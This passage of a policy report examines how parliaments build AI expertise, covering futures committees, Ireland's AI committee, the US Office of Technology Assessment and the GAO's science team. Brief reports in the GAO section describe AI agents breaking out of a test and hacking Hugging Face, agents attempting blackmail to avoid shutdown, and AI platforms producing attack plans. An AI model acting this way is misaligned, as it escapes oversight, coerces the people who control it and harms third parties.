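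The main evidence comes from two officials with unusual powers. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, appointed Shlomo Shoham as Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001. Shoham could attend committee meetings, recommend laws and delay bills in any field except defence and foreign policy. Many senior members questioned these powers. In 2006 Shoham's term ended, the post's main sponsor left politics, and nobody replaced Shoham. Hungary's parliament created an Ombudsman for Future Generations in 2008, with powers to investigate and potentially to delay policy. The first ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, divided members, especially over the economic cost of intervening. In 2012, after a change of majority, parliament merged the post into the office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, which left it much weaker.

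Argentina's case fits the argument less well. In 2019 its Senate set up a purely consultative commission to study the future of work. The commission closed within months, when the government changed, without issuing its report. It had no power that could have threatened anyone, but it had too few supporters to survive.

The two strong bodies that failed are a small sample, and each consisted of one person. A single official who delays a bill has no party colleagues in the chamber and is easier to remove than a committee of 17 members from every group. The study found no parliament that had given a futures committee the power to delay bills, so nobody knows how long such a committee would last. Chile's committee has influenced legislation and survived since 2012. Its members are senators who could persuade other senators, and they had no veto to provoke them with. Any committee that wants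 to work on frontier AI can take the same approach.

Futures committees do not always last. The Philippine committee was still temporary in 2023, and Iceland's was due to run only until the end of the parliamentary term. Aceituno lists a lower-house commission in Mexico that lasted from 2004 to 2006.

### AI at the world summits

Members of these committees have discussed advanced AI mostly with one another, at world summits that host parliaments organise with the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU). The first took place in Helsinki in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released, and delegates agreed on eight points for future cooperation.

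The second summit, held in Montevideo from 25 to 27 September 2023, focused mainly on AI. A facilitator's account, Engaged Foresight's *Second World Summit of the Committees of the future 2023*, puts attendance at over 300 people from 70 parliaments, far more parliaments than have a futures committee. Two multilingual workshops covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Participants discussed what AGI would mean for parliaments' current agenda and for the future of parliaments. Representatives of leading AI developers also attended the summit. The facilitator was delighted with the "intense exchanges" but does not report any questions that legislators asked the companies or any answers the companies gave.

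Delegations from 17 committees met in Santiago, Chile, on 13 and 14 January 2025. The rapid development of AI was one of four main themes, alongside digitalisation, ocean pollution and outer space. The IPU's *Third World Summit of the Committees of the Future* (2025), the outcome document, lists about twenty things the delegations would "endeavour" to do. These include establishing a legislative framework for AI that rests on human rights and supports innovation while limiting risks, making sure that parliaments can understand emerging technologies, and requiring governments to report regularly to parliament on their long-term plans, much as Finland's government does. The document does not mention safety tests, access to models or what developers should disclose.

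The legislators who met in Kuala Lumpur from 28 to 30 November 2025 went further. About 200 members of parliament, staff and experts attended the event, which was a conference on AI rather than a meeting of futures committees. According to BGIPU's *At joint IPU/CPA/UNDP Conference in Malaysia global legislators call for AI guardrails*, their declaration called for international cooperation on global red lines for AI, so that technology companies would not have sole power to decide. The recommendations to parliaments themselves were milder and included assessing their own readiness for AI, supporting public education, reviewing data protection and cybersecurity laws, and investigating gender bias.

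The IPU has since given more attention to frontier AI. In Istanbul in April 2026, its committee on democracy and human rights adopted a motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence*, which recognised risks that need "urgent, informed and sustained parliamentary engagement". Later that year the IPU announced a webinar, *Extreme risks from AI*, on four dangers: offensive cyber capabilities, help for non-experts in making biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of human control over autonomous systems. The organisers argued that experts can estimate such risks but that elected representatives have to help decide how much risk a society will accept. That is a good reason to involve legislators, but it applies to any committee, not only to futures committees. The speakers included Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives,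 and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. The programme listed none of the speakers as a member of a futures committee.

### Ireland's committee on AI

Some parliaments have preferred a committee that deals only with AI. In Ireland, members of the enterprise committee studied AI in the workplace, found the subject too big for an ordinary committee, and recommended a special committee to examine AI across the whole of society. The Oireachtas (2023), Ireland's parliament, announced the recommendation in October 2023. The resulting Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which is chaired by Malcolm Byrne and has members from both houses, held hearings between June and November 2025.

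RTÉ, the national broadcaster, reported that the witnesses came from a broad range of sectors and groups in Irish society. In December the committee published a first interim report with 85 recommendations, including that parliament make the committee permanent. eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation* describes another recommendation, about the national AI Office that the government planned to open by August 2026. Members wanted the office to have independence, resources and its own technical experts, because the state both uses AI systems and supports the bodies that regulate them. They also wanted Ireland to treat the EU's AI Act as a minimum.

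A government that receives 85 recommendations can choose the easy ones. But unlike the Finnish resolution on AI, the recommendation on the AI Office was specific enough for anyone to check later whether ministers had followed it. It named an institution, identified what was wrong with the plan and gave a reason.

The second interim report followed on 9 June 2026. It made 39 recommendations and again called for an AI Office outside any government department, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026). In *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from his party, Fine Gael, the vice-chair, James Geoghegan, highlighted the report's call for a citizens' assembly on AI.

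Eight days later the government approved a bill that sets up the office as an independent statutory body. The bill has 139 sections, and the government had published an outline of it in February, so officials had very probably settled the office's status before the committee's June report came out. The December report had more time to influence them, though they may have reached the same view without it.

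Lynch and Davis (2026), in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing by parliament's own researchers, record that the minister sent the bill's outline to the enterprise committee, together with a separate bill on data. Parliament did not ask the AI committee to examine it. The enterprise committee held public hearings on four days between February and May, but had not published its report by 23 June, the day before the bill's first main debate. Lynch and Davis had only a few days between the bill's publication and that debate, so they had to cut back a planned comparison with other EU countries. The AI committee's members, who had spent a year on AI, therefore had no formal part in this stage of the country's main AI bill, and the rest of parliament debated it without the enterprise committee's findings.

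The bill would have given Irish members little power over frontier AI in any case. It adds no duties for developers, because the EU's AI Act already applies directly in Ireland. It creates only the bodies and penalties to enforce that Act. *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026), from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that recent EU amendments put the European Commission's AI Office in charge of enforcement for general-purpose models. Irish members can ask their ministers what position Ireland takes in Brussels and can invite developers to a hearing, but the Irish regulator whose independence they defended will not police frontier models.

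Other parliaments are considering the same design. Romania has proposed an AI committee of its own, the Inter-Parliamentary Union reported in July 2026.

### The European Parliament's special committee

The European Parliament had an earlier, temporary committee, the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age, which had 33 members and worked from September 2020 to March 2022. It was meant to produce a long-term plan for the EU, and its final report dealt largely with how Europe could catch up in AI and set standards that others would follow. The full parliament adopted the report in May 2022 by 495 votes to 34.

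The special committee had no power over legislation. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the bill went to standing committees, as later happened in Ireland. The special committee's work influenced the act partly through its chair, Dragoș Tudorache, who became one of the parliament's two lead negotiators on it, with Benifei. Finnish members have likewise used what they learned in other posts.

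ChatGPT came out in November 2022, six months after the vote on the final report. The committee had spent 18 months on AI, but it no longer existed in 2023, when the parliament had to work out its position on the models behind such products.

### One question put to both designs

A member might propose that developers must notify a public authority 30 days before they release a frontier model, and hand over their test results. Parliament would have to decide which models the rule covers, whether in-house use counts as release, who reads the results, and whether the authority can stop a release or only ask questions. EU countries would start from the AI Act, which already requires developers to notify the Commission of models trained with computing power above a set threshold.

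A futures committee would be well placed to explain why the question matters. Its members could consider cyberattacks, elections and jobs together, whereas a defence or employment committee would consider only its own subject. They could also revisit the rule five years later, when the threshold no longer fitted the technology. But they would struggle to agree on the 30-day delay. Developers would object that it helps foreign competitors, parties would take sides, and a committee that depends on consensus would be tempted to recommend that the government "monitor developments". Members would also need to hear from people who have tested frontier models.

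An AI committee could hold a month of hearings on the proposal, asking developers how long their own tests take, the regulator whether it has staff to read the results, and former employees what a company might leave out. Its members would already know the vocabulary and would not have to protect a tradition of unanimity. They could settle on a number of days and a definition of release. But if the committee then closed, nobody in parliament would be specifically responsible for checking whether notices arrived or anyone read them. The Irish and European cases also suggest that another committee would handle the bill.

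A parliament can fix both weaknesses of an AI committee by making it permanent, as the Irish members asked, and sending it the bills on its subject. It would then be an ordinary standing committee with a narrow field, and would have to defend its remit against the committees for industry, justice and the interior. A futures committee avoids such disputes by not handling bills, but for the same reason it would struggle to turn the 30-day proposal into law. In a parliament with both, the AI committee could handle the bill and question the companies, while the futures committee pressed the government to report every year on how the notices were working.

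## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

In its last years OTA had a staff of about 200, compared with four at Finland's Committee for the Future. Over two decades it published some 750 reports and papers. Its record is some of the best evidence on premise 2, about expertise, and its closure is relevant to independence, speed and whether anyone acts on the findings.

### Why Congress wanted its own experts

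In 1963 George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, complained that its members were not scientists and had to take a great deal on faith. The same year, Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often relied on the testimony of the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. Both speeches appear in the Congressional Research Service's history *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Legislators now make much the same complaint about AI companies, although in 1963 the executive branch held most of the knowledge.

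Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a science subcommittee, began proposing a technology assessment agency in 1967, and Congress took five years to create one. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a history of the office, records that some critics expected an "Office of Technology Harassment", and that the management writer Peter Drucker predicted a fiasco because nobody can know the long-term effects of a new technology. Congress finally acted because it distrusted the Johnson and Nixon administrations at a time when members had to decide on missile defences, a supersonic airliner and the future of the Apollo programme. Chuck Mosher, a Republican, told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive branch's experts.

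### Law, money and staff

President Nixon signed the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, Public Law 92-484, on 13 October of that year. The office's basic task under the Act was to give Congress early indications of technology's probable effects, good and bad. Congress did not define the term "technology assessment".

A Technology Assessment Board set the office's policy. It had six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each house, and the director was a thirteenth, non-voting member. Because the parties had equal votes, the majority party could not outvote the minority as it can on an ordinary committee. The chair alternated between the Senate and the House with each new Congress. The board appointed the director for six years and could dismiss the director sooner. It also appointed ten eminent outsiders to an advisory council, alongside the heads of the Congressional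 Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

Only the chair of a congressional committee, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start a study. A chair could act for the committee's senior minority member or for a majority of its members. Ordinary members of Congress had no right to request a study, which mattered a great deal in 1995.

Two other clauses would matter for work on frontier AI. One required executive agencies to give the office any information it asked for (the board could also compel witnesses and documents, but apparently never did). The other barred the office from operating laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. Read literally, it would stop the office from testing an AI model itself, so the office would have to commission the tests from somebody else.

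The budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. From 1985 Congress limited the office to 143 employees, and temporary staff and contractors made up the rest of the 200. According to the office's *The Assessment Process*, 58 per cent of the research staff had doctorates, and about 40 per cent held temporary posts tied to particular studies. The office could thus bring in a specialist for a year or two without creating a permanent post. However, a former employee told The New Atlantis that people with only a scientific training often left within months because they disliked the "messiness of policy".

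The 750 publications include background papers and memoranda as well as a few hundred book-length assessments. At its busiest, the office published 20 to 30 reports a year, each costing around half a million dollars, on subjects as varied as hip fractures and Russian nuclear proliferation.

### How the office made a report

An assessment usually began with a letter from a committee chair, in most cases with the support of the senior member from the other party. OTA's staff checked whether they had the people for the job, whether they could add anything useful, and whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. They also tended to consult other committees with a claim to the subject, so that no powerful chair was taken by surprise. The director then put a proposal to the board, which decided whether to approve the study.

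Next the staff assembled an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel met two or three times. OTA looked for disagreement on these panels and did not try to resolve it. Members could criticise drafts and suggest other approaches, but none had a veto because OTA alone was responsible for the text. For a 1993 study of the costs of developing drugs, OTA brought together economists, activists and drug company officials. The study took no side on whether companies were profiteering, but it established that government laboratories had no mechanism for protecting the public's investment in the drugs they helped to discover.

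The staff did most of the research and writing, and hired contractors for case studies or data analysis. A draft went to outside reviewers and the director, then to the board, which had to authorise its release. The committee that had asked for the study received the full report, every member of Congress received a summary, and the public could read the report unless it was classified. Some found even the one-page summaries too long, and a senator once asked the director whether they could fit on an index card. The process took one to two years.

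The office's reports set out several policy options, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, but did not recommend one. Roger Herdman, the last director, described the office's job the same way to Reppert in *Internal Problems Confront OTA In Wake Of John Gibbons's Move*. The lack of recommendations exasperated some legislators, who wanted clear advice. But recommending an option would have meant taking a side in a vote, often against half of the office's own board.

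OTA stayed neutral about policy options but stated its findings clearly. When a committee asked about the polygraph in 1983, OTA reviewed the published studies and found that using the test to screen employees had no scientific validity. Congress restricted employers' use of the test in 1988, in part because of that finding.

### One report: electronic surveillance, 1985

In the mid-1980s a House judiciary subcommittee and the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether wiretapping law still fitted the technology. The main statute dated from 1968, when surveillance mostly meant telephone taps and hidden microphones, but by 1985 people had begun to use electronic mail, pagers and mobile phones. OTA responded with *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985).

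The advisory panel had 20 members, among them a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, retired computer industry executives and several political scientists. OTA also held a workshop with officials from the FBI and the Justice Department, defence lawyers and civil liberties campaigners. The staff sent a questionnaire to the main parts of 13 cabinet departments and to 20 independent agencies, but left out the intelligence agencies because the study was unclassified. Of the 142 bodies that replied, 35 were using or planning to use electronic surveillance, and six of these listed the monitoring or interception of electronic mail.

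The analysis of electronic mail shows the method at its best. OTA divided a message's journey into five stages at which somebody could intercept it, and worked out what protection applied at each:

1. While the message sat on the sender's computer, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches probably protected it from the government, but no specific federal statute protected it from anyone else.
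2. In transit it had almost no protection. The 1968 law covered only interception by ear, and a message sent as data makes no sound.
3. In the recipient's electronic mailbox, the position was much as on the sender's computer.
4. If the mail company printed the message for delivery by post, nothing protected it until it was in an envelope.
5. The company kept a copy for its own records. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1976 that a bank's records of its customers belong to the bank, so the sender might have no ground to object if the company handed that copy over.

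A first-class letter had strong protection at every stage of delivery. OTA gave Congress three options for electronic mail: give it the same protection throughout, set different levels of protection for different stages, or wait until the technology and the case law had developed further. It recommended none of them. Its summary hinted that Congress should act, though, warning that leaving surveillance law as it stood would prolong the confusion and ignore judges who had asked Congress for guidance.

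Members had introduced bills in both houses on 19 September 1985, a few weeks before the report came out. The House subcommittee that had asked for the study held the hearings on its bill, and the manager of the OTA programme that produced the report testified. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), both houses had passed the measure by 2 October 1986. The text in the Congressional Record's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (1986) adds "electronic" communications to the wiretap law and extends the definition of interception beyond listening, which closes the gap that OTA had described at the second stage. The act protected messages in transit more than messages in a provider's storage, an approach closest to OTA's second option.

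OTA did not cause this law, since the bills predated its report. It gave an early, accurate account of the old law's failures to a committee that already wanted to legislate. According to ITPro's *What is the Electronic Communications and Privacy Act?*, fewer than 20,000 computers hosted internet services in 1986.

A similar study of frontier AI could follow a model from training through in-house use to release and identify the stages at which a developer is obliged to give anyone information. Most of that work would require good lawyers and engineers but no company secrets. The 1985 report also shows the method's limits. OTA asked the operators of 85 government databases, holding about 288 million records, how accurate those records were. None supplied figures, mostly because they had never collected any. The extent of surveillance by private companies also remained unknown.

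### Senator Kennedy and the fight over staff

The office that produced this report had nearly collapsed eight years earlier. When it opened in 1974, with Daddario as its first director, several board members placed their own aides on its staff. In 1976 a House commission judged that it was falling well short of expectations. Daddario abruptly resigned in May 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, had done most to secure the office's first funding and had just become the board's chair for the second time. Newspapers reported that he had forced Daddario out to make room for a long-time aide. A Republican member left the board, calling it a "one-man operation", and a prominent Democrat on it made a similar complaint. The columnist William Safire predicted a stream of reports proving Kennedy right about everything. Kennedy denied trying to take over, and Daddario always denied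 that he had been forced out.

Whoever was right about Kennedy, the board had equal numbers from each party from the beginning, and that did not prevent the scandal. The law kept either party from outvoting the other, but it did not stop individual members from treating the staff as their own.

Russell Peterson, a chemist and former Republican governor of Delaware, became director on the condition that he could hire and fire staff. He removed the board members' aides, even though one senator on the board had threatened to halve the budget if he did. Peterson later recalled replying that half the budget and a credible organisation would be better than twice the budget and no credibility.

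Peterson was less careful about the office's agenda. After consulting more than 5,000 outsiders, the staff drew up a list of priorities that included population growth and contraception, which infuriated Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican. Peterson's deputy later said that the director's environmentalism interfered with objective analysis. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half.

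John Gibbons, a physicist, succeeded Peterson and stayed until 1993. He kept the independent staff and dropped the attempt to set a national agenda. *Office of Technology Assessment*, an encyclopedia entry, calls the office in this period an "obedient respondent" to committee requests. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman writes that the change distanced the board from the work, and that board members no longer chose the staff or the advisory panels. Under this compromise, the staff controlled the findings of studies that politicians requested. A 1988 Associated Press headline called OTA a "nonpartisan player".

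### The missile-defence paper of 1984

In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the United States from ballistic missiles. OTA hired the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, to examine whether lasers and similar weapons in space could shoot missiles down. In a background paper published in April 1984, Carter concluded that the prospect of a defence that worked as hoped was too remote to be a basis for national policy.

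The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Experts from the missile-defence programme and from Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory, disputed its technical accuracy. Gibbons had three outside analysts review it. They praised Carter's work and advised against withdrawal, and OTA left the paper in circulation. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published an attack that November, which the Congressional Research Service summarises. Heritage accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme, said the paper had revealed sensitive information, and objected that Gibbons's reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence. In the same publication, Heritage praised OTA's quality controls in general as careful and complete.

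Gibbons's refusal showed that the executive could not make the office retract a finding. But the critics had a fair objection to the procedure, because the paper was one contractor's work on the most divisive military question of the day, prepared without the usual panel of people with opposing views. OTA followed it with a full and more balanced assessment in 1985 and a report in 1988 whose classified version ran to about 900 pages. Both were also pessimistic, and Democrats used the 1988 report to argue for scaling the programme back. Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, said that year that OTA had long since given up any pretence of objectivity.

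An office that told legislators a leading developer's safety claims did not hold up could expect similar treatment, especially if the government's policy depended on that developer. A full panel would deprive opponents of their easiest complaint, though it would not make the finding popular.

### Why Congress closed it

In November 1994 the Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, on a programme that included cutting committee staff by a third. OTA closed on 29 September 1995, and the law that ended its funding took effect that November. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

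The debates of 1995 do not fit very well with Moran's account of the closure as the conservative movement's revenge on a source of independent expertise. Ron Packard, the Republican who steered the cut through the House, said OTA had done a good job and had "good, solid professionals". The Republican senators Ted Stevens and Chuck Grassley defended it, while Harry Reid, a Democrat, called it a luxury.

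Cost was not the reason Congress closed OTA either. Its budget was about one per cent of what Congress spent on itself. Grassley told the Senate that one OTA study, of a plan to buy computers for the Social Security Administration, had saved $368 million, or nearly 17 years of the office's budget. That figure came from a supporter, but opponents who cared mainly about cost also had a cheaper alternative. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative, proposed moving OTA into the Congressional Research Service, cutting 50 of its 190 jobs and reducing its budget by about a third, to $15 million. The Librarian of Congress, who was responsible for the research service, fought the plan, the Senate's appropriations committee rejected it, and it never became law.

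Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, argue that the new Republican leadership wanted to abolish OTA as a symbol, because cutting one of Congress's own agencies would give them the moral authority to make deep cuts in the executive branch. Their best evidence is David Mason's testimony for the Heritage Foundation in April 1995. Mason told the House appropriations committee that OTA did "good work and useful work" and suggested it as a model for other agencies, but still called for its abolition.

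The wish for a symbol explains why Congress was ready to close an agency, but not why it chose OTA. Between 1994 and 1996 the GAO lost about a fifth of its staff and the Congressional Research Service about an eighth, but both survived. Packard justified the choice by saying that those two agencies could do OTA's work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and The New Atlantis found no other organisation that did the same work. An employee of the research service recalled that anything that took two weeks used to count as a major project there.

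The role of perceived bias is harder to assess because, according to The New Atlantis, many leading Republicans believed OTA was too liberal but rarely said so in public. The belief probably made the decision to close the office easier. But the charge dated from the 1970s, and OTA had survived much worse moments. Congress, with Republicans in control of the Senate, raised the office's staff limit from 139 to 143 for the fiscal year that began six months after the missile-defence paper.

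Complaints about slowness were almost as old, and they were fair. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee after the Republican victory, later said that reports too often arrived after Congress had made its decision. Former staff answered that they worked on slow-building problems rather than immediate crises, and the polygraph and surveillance reports both arrived in time for legislation. Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* adds that as assessments accumulated, the staff could build narrower studies on them. Congress also turned to the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, whose studies often took longer than OTA's. Slowness was therefore more a justification for closing OTA in 1995 than a cause, though a delay of 18 months would do more harm with frontier AI.

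Goldman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, attributes the closure to too few members using the office. Goldman wants Congress to rebuild OTA, and so has a reason to favour a cause that better design could fix. Still, this explanation accounts better than the others for why Congress closed OTA rather than another agency. The Congressional Research Service answered about half a million questions a year from members and their staff, so every office on Capitol Hill would have noticed its absence. OTA worked for committee chairs, so most of the members who voted on its future had never been able to ask it for a study. In the 1994 election, the Democrats who had been its main customers lost their chairs, and many new members arrived who, according to The New Atlantis, hardly knew that OTA existed.

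## What Congress has used since, and the 2026 bills

The GAO, one of the two agencies that were supposed to take over OTA's work, did not start doing technology assessments until 2002, and it hired its first chief scientist in 2008. In January 2019 the agency, by then called the Government Accountability Office, set up a specialist team, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA). STAA is the closest thing to OTA that Congress has today, and opponents of reviving OTA usually cite it.

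### A technology team inside an audit agency

GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), an update that congressional appropriators had requested, is the fullest description of the agency's STAA team. It gives the team's size as 49 people in 2019 and a projected 175 in 2025. The staff held 42 doctorates, so about a quarter of a team of 175 would have one, compared with more than half of OTA's research staff.

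STAA's products differ mainly in how long they take. A technology assessment is a long report with policy options, and STAA published 32 between 2019 and early 2025. A Science & Tech Spotlight is a two-page explainer that takes about three months. Staff also check draft bills and help members prepare for hearings, sometimes within 24 hours. They did this more than 90 times in 2024. STAA issued six technology assessments that year, two of them on generative AI. At its busiest, OTA published three to five times as many with a staff of similar size, but the GAO's scientists also contribute to audits of federal research programmes.

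An audit examines how well a federal agency does its job and recommends changes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), for example, examines how agencies buy AI and recommends that they collect and apply lessons from past purchases. A report about a private developer cannot make such recommendations, so STAA's technology assessments follow OTA's form and present several options without a recommendation.

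Unlike OTA, STAA has no board of legislators from both parties to approve its studies and release its reports. The Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, is responsible for them. STAA often starts an assessment on its own initiative, as it did with a 2023 report on fusion energy that it hoped would serve four committees and eight individual members. This is useful for a fast-moving subject because the staff can begin before any committee chair thinks to ask, but it also means that a report may appear when no chair is waiting for it.

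Senator Grassley, who sat on OTA's board, predicted in 1995 that this work would end up at the GAO, and did not welcome it. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) reports that he told the Senate that only four per cent of the GAO's staff had doctorates, that it worked like an audit unit, and that it had relied on OTA for the science in its own studies. His point about qualifications no longer applies to STAA, though his criticism of its working habits partly does. The GAO still has no bipartisan board.

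In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration reviewed six kinds of scientific support for Congress and found gaps in four: contacts with outside experts, consultation, short and medium-length reports, and horizon scanning (the search for early signs of important technologies). Full technology assessments, OTA's main product, were not among the gaps. The academy recommended enlarging the existing agencies and adding a small advisory office. Congress enlarged the agencies but did not add the office, as Mark Takano, a California Democrat who has led the recent attempts to revive OTA, complained to House appropriators (Takano 2024). The GAO has since substantially closed all four gaps, by its own assessment.

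The Congressional Research Service covers every subject before Congress, and its analysts can tell a representative within days what a state's AI law requires or what earlier Congresses tried. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*, by CSRL, a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader, points out that the service has no dedicated technology assessment staff, so it would be hard for anyone there to spend a year studying how developers test their models.

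### What STAA has told Congress about agents and cyberattacks

GAO's two-page *Science & Tech Spotlight* on AI agents (September 2025) explained how they work, how mature they were and what could go wrong. It described agents as limited to specific uses such as software development and driverless vehicles, and cited a study in which the best agent completed about 30 per cent of software tasks by itself. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face.

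The Spotlight's account of the risks has aged better. It mentioned a test in which agents tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. It also warned that many existing test methods do not suit agents because they ignore how an agent interacts with the systems around it. It ended with questions for policymakers, such as how to evaluate an agent before deploying it. It named no developer or model, so a legislator could not have used it to question a particular company.

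A full assessment, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), followed on 20 November 2026. It examines how AI has helped attackers, how defenders use it, what difficulties they face, and what policymakers could do. GAO staff reviewed the literature and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts.

They found that attackers had begun to use AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. In February 2026, an attacker with few skills used several commercial AI services to exploit devices with weak passwords. In a case from June, attackers set agents to look for new techniques in security research, try them against different security products and report the results.

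The GAO's most important finding for frontier AI is that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in cyberattack or defence. A developer that releases a model based on its own cybersecurity tests is therefore using a standard that others have not agreed to. The lack of agreed criteria would be a good starting point for a hearing.

The assessment offers 16 policy options, most of them for organisations that use AI tools to defend themselves. The options include requiring a person to authorise consequential actions that an AI system initiates in cybersecurity, and expanding the environments available for testing AI. Judging by their titles, none would require a developer to test a model or disclose anything before releasing it. The GAO, though it is Congress's own expert body, relied on what companies had published for its two example attacks.

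It is unclear how long the work took. *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, an entry in the project database of EPTA, a European network of technology assessment bodies, gives May 2026 as the starting date. But the report has a lower job number than the September 2025 Spotlight, which suggests that the GAO opened the project more than a year before publishing the report.

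The GAO's investigators have also tested undercover whether leading AI platforms would help plan an attack, which OTA's statute would probably have prevented OTA from doing. The GAO described the test in November 2026, and according to the title of the accompanying report, the testers used common platforms to create "viable attack plans". An undercover test does not need the company's permission, and the company cannot prepare for it. But investigators posing as customers can reach only what customers can reach, which excludes the unreleased models that legislators know least about.

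Some requests to the GAO concern subjects other than danger. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a framework the GAO published in May, responds to a request for a way to compare American AI with that of other countries, and is meant to help analysts find ways to improve US competitiveness. An office that works on request will study the risks of frontier models only if members ask about them or its staff are free to start studies on their own.

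### The attempt to halve the GAO's budget

MeriTalk, a trade news site, reported that the GAO asked for $933 million for the 2026 fiscal year, 15 per cent more than it was receiving, partly to expand its work on science and technology. House Republicans instead proposed a 49 per cent cut. The House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) went to the full House on 30 June 2025.

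Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, had written to appropriators five days earlier. According to MeriTalk, he warned that the GAO would have to shed at least 2,200 people, or 63 per cent of its workforce, and that the cut would reverse Congress's instruction to build up scientific expertise. Duffany quotes Dodaro as also writing in the letter that the agency would stop all technical assistance and curtail its investment in science and technology. The same bill would have cut the Congressional Research Service by 10 per cent.

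The cut failed. The spending deal that ended a 43-day government shutdown in November 2025 also set Congress's own budget for 2026, FedScoop reported. The GAO received about $812 million (a figure derived from its later budget request), almost the same as the year before.

The bill's drafters do not seem to have been targeting STAA. Roll Call (2026) reports that they also tried to bar the GAO from suing for the release of impounded funds, money that Congress has approved but the president withholds. Being part of a larger agency might have saved OTA in 1995, but it put STAA at risk in 2025 because the GAO was in a dispute over presidential spending.

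Even without the cut, the GAO is shrinking. It requested $860 million for 2027, 5.9 per cent more than in 2026, but expected that sum to pay for 10.2 per cent fewer staff than it had at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The projection of 175 people for STAA may therefore not reflect its present size.

### Earlier attempts to bring OTA back

Members have repeatedly tried to reopen OTA by funding it in spending bills. Rush Holt, a physicist in the House, proposed budget amendments for years. Cahlink (2019) reported in *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed* that House Democrats wanted to give the office $6 million for 2020. The House put the money in its draft budget, but the Senate took it out.

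Takano introduced a bill to rename and modernise the office the same year. It had 51 co-sponsors, including just one Republican, Elise Stefanik of New York. The next Congress's version had 31 co-sponsors and the one after that had 11. In the Senate, the Republican Thom Tillis sponsored companion bills with Democrats in 2019 and in the 2023–24 Congress, but did not plan to sponsor another in the present Congress. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million, the same amount as six years earlier, although prices had risen by about a quarter.

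Support for the bill shrank between 2019 and 2024, while generative AI reached the public and the GAO built up STAA. That decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has made Congress eager for expertise. Some members may have decided that STAA was enough, or that the bill had no chance.

### The Congressional Office of Technology

On 29 October 2026 Takano tried again with the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, H.R. 10946. Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster joined him, as did Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Based on Duffany's account of the earlier bills, Obernolte would be the first House Republican since Stefanik to support one.

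The bill would revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, sets out the main provisions:

- The office would report on emerging trends in science and technology that are of national importance.
- It would answer questions within two weeks.
- Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups, for up to one year each.
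- It would coordinate with the GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work.
- The bill names no sum of money.

Takano's earlier bills show how the sponsors have wanted to change the 1972 Act. According to the American Institute of Physics's summary of the 2019 version, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, the bill would have renamed OTA, revised its duties and made it publish all its final assessments. The Office of Rep. Takano (2019) said that any member could request an assessment, though OTA's bipartisan board would still decide which requests to accept. Leaders of both parties would have appointed the board. Staff could have given briefings without the board's approval and would have had to share preliminary findings during a study.

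If the 2026 bill keeps these rules, it would open the office to ordinary members, who could not ask OTA for a study. Goldman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, cites Harvard research which found that advice affects decisions only when it is salient, credible and legitimate. The research also found that trying to improve one of these qualities usually weakens another. Goldman thinks OTA earned trust but never became salient, meaning useful to members when they needed to decide.

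The two-week deadline is an attempt to fix that, but it leaves less time for checking. Suppose a developer publishes a long safety report and a representative asks whether it is convincing. In two weeks, a few engineers could read the report, call people who have tested earlier models, and list the dangerous abilities that the developer did not test for. They could not repeat the tests or, as OTA did, send a draft to a panel of critics. Their answer would arrive in time for a hearing but would be easier for the developer to dispute.

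Short postings involve a similar trade-off. An engineer straight from a frontier AI company would know current practice better than almost any career official, but would return to industry within a year. Many such engineers would leave before a full assessment came out, so the office would need permanent staff to finish longer studies.

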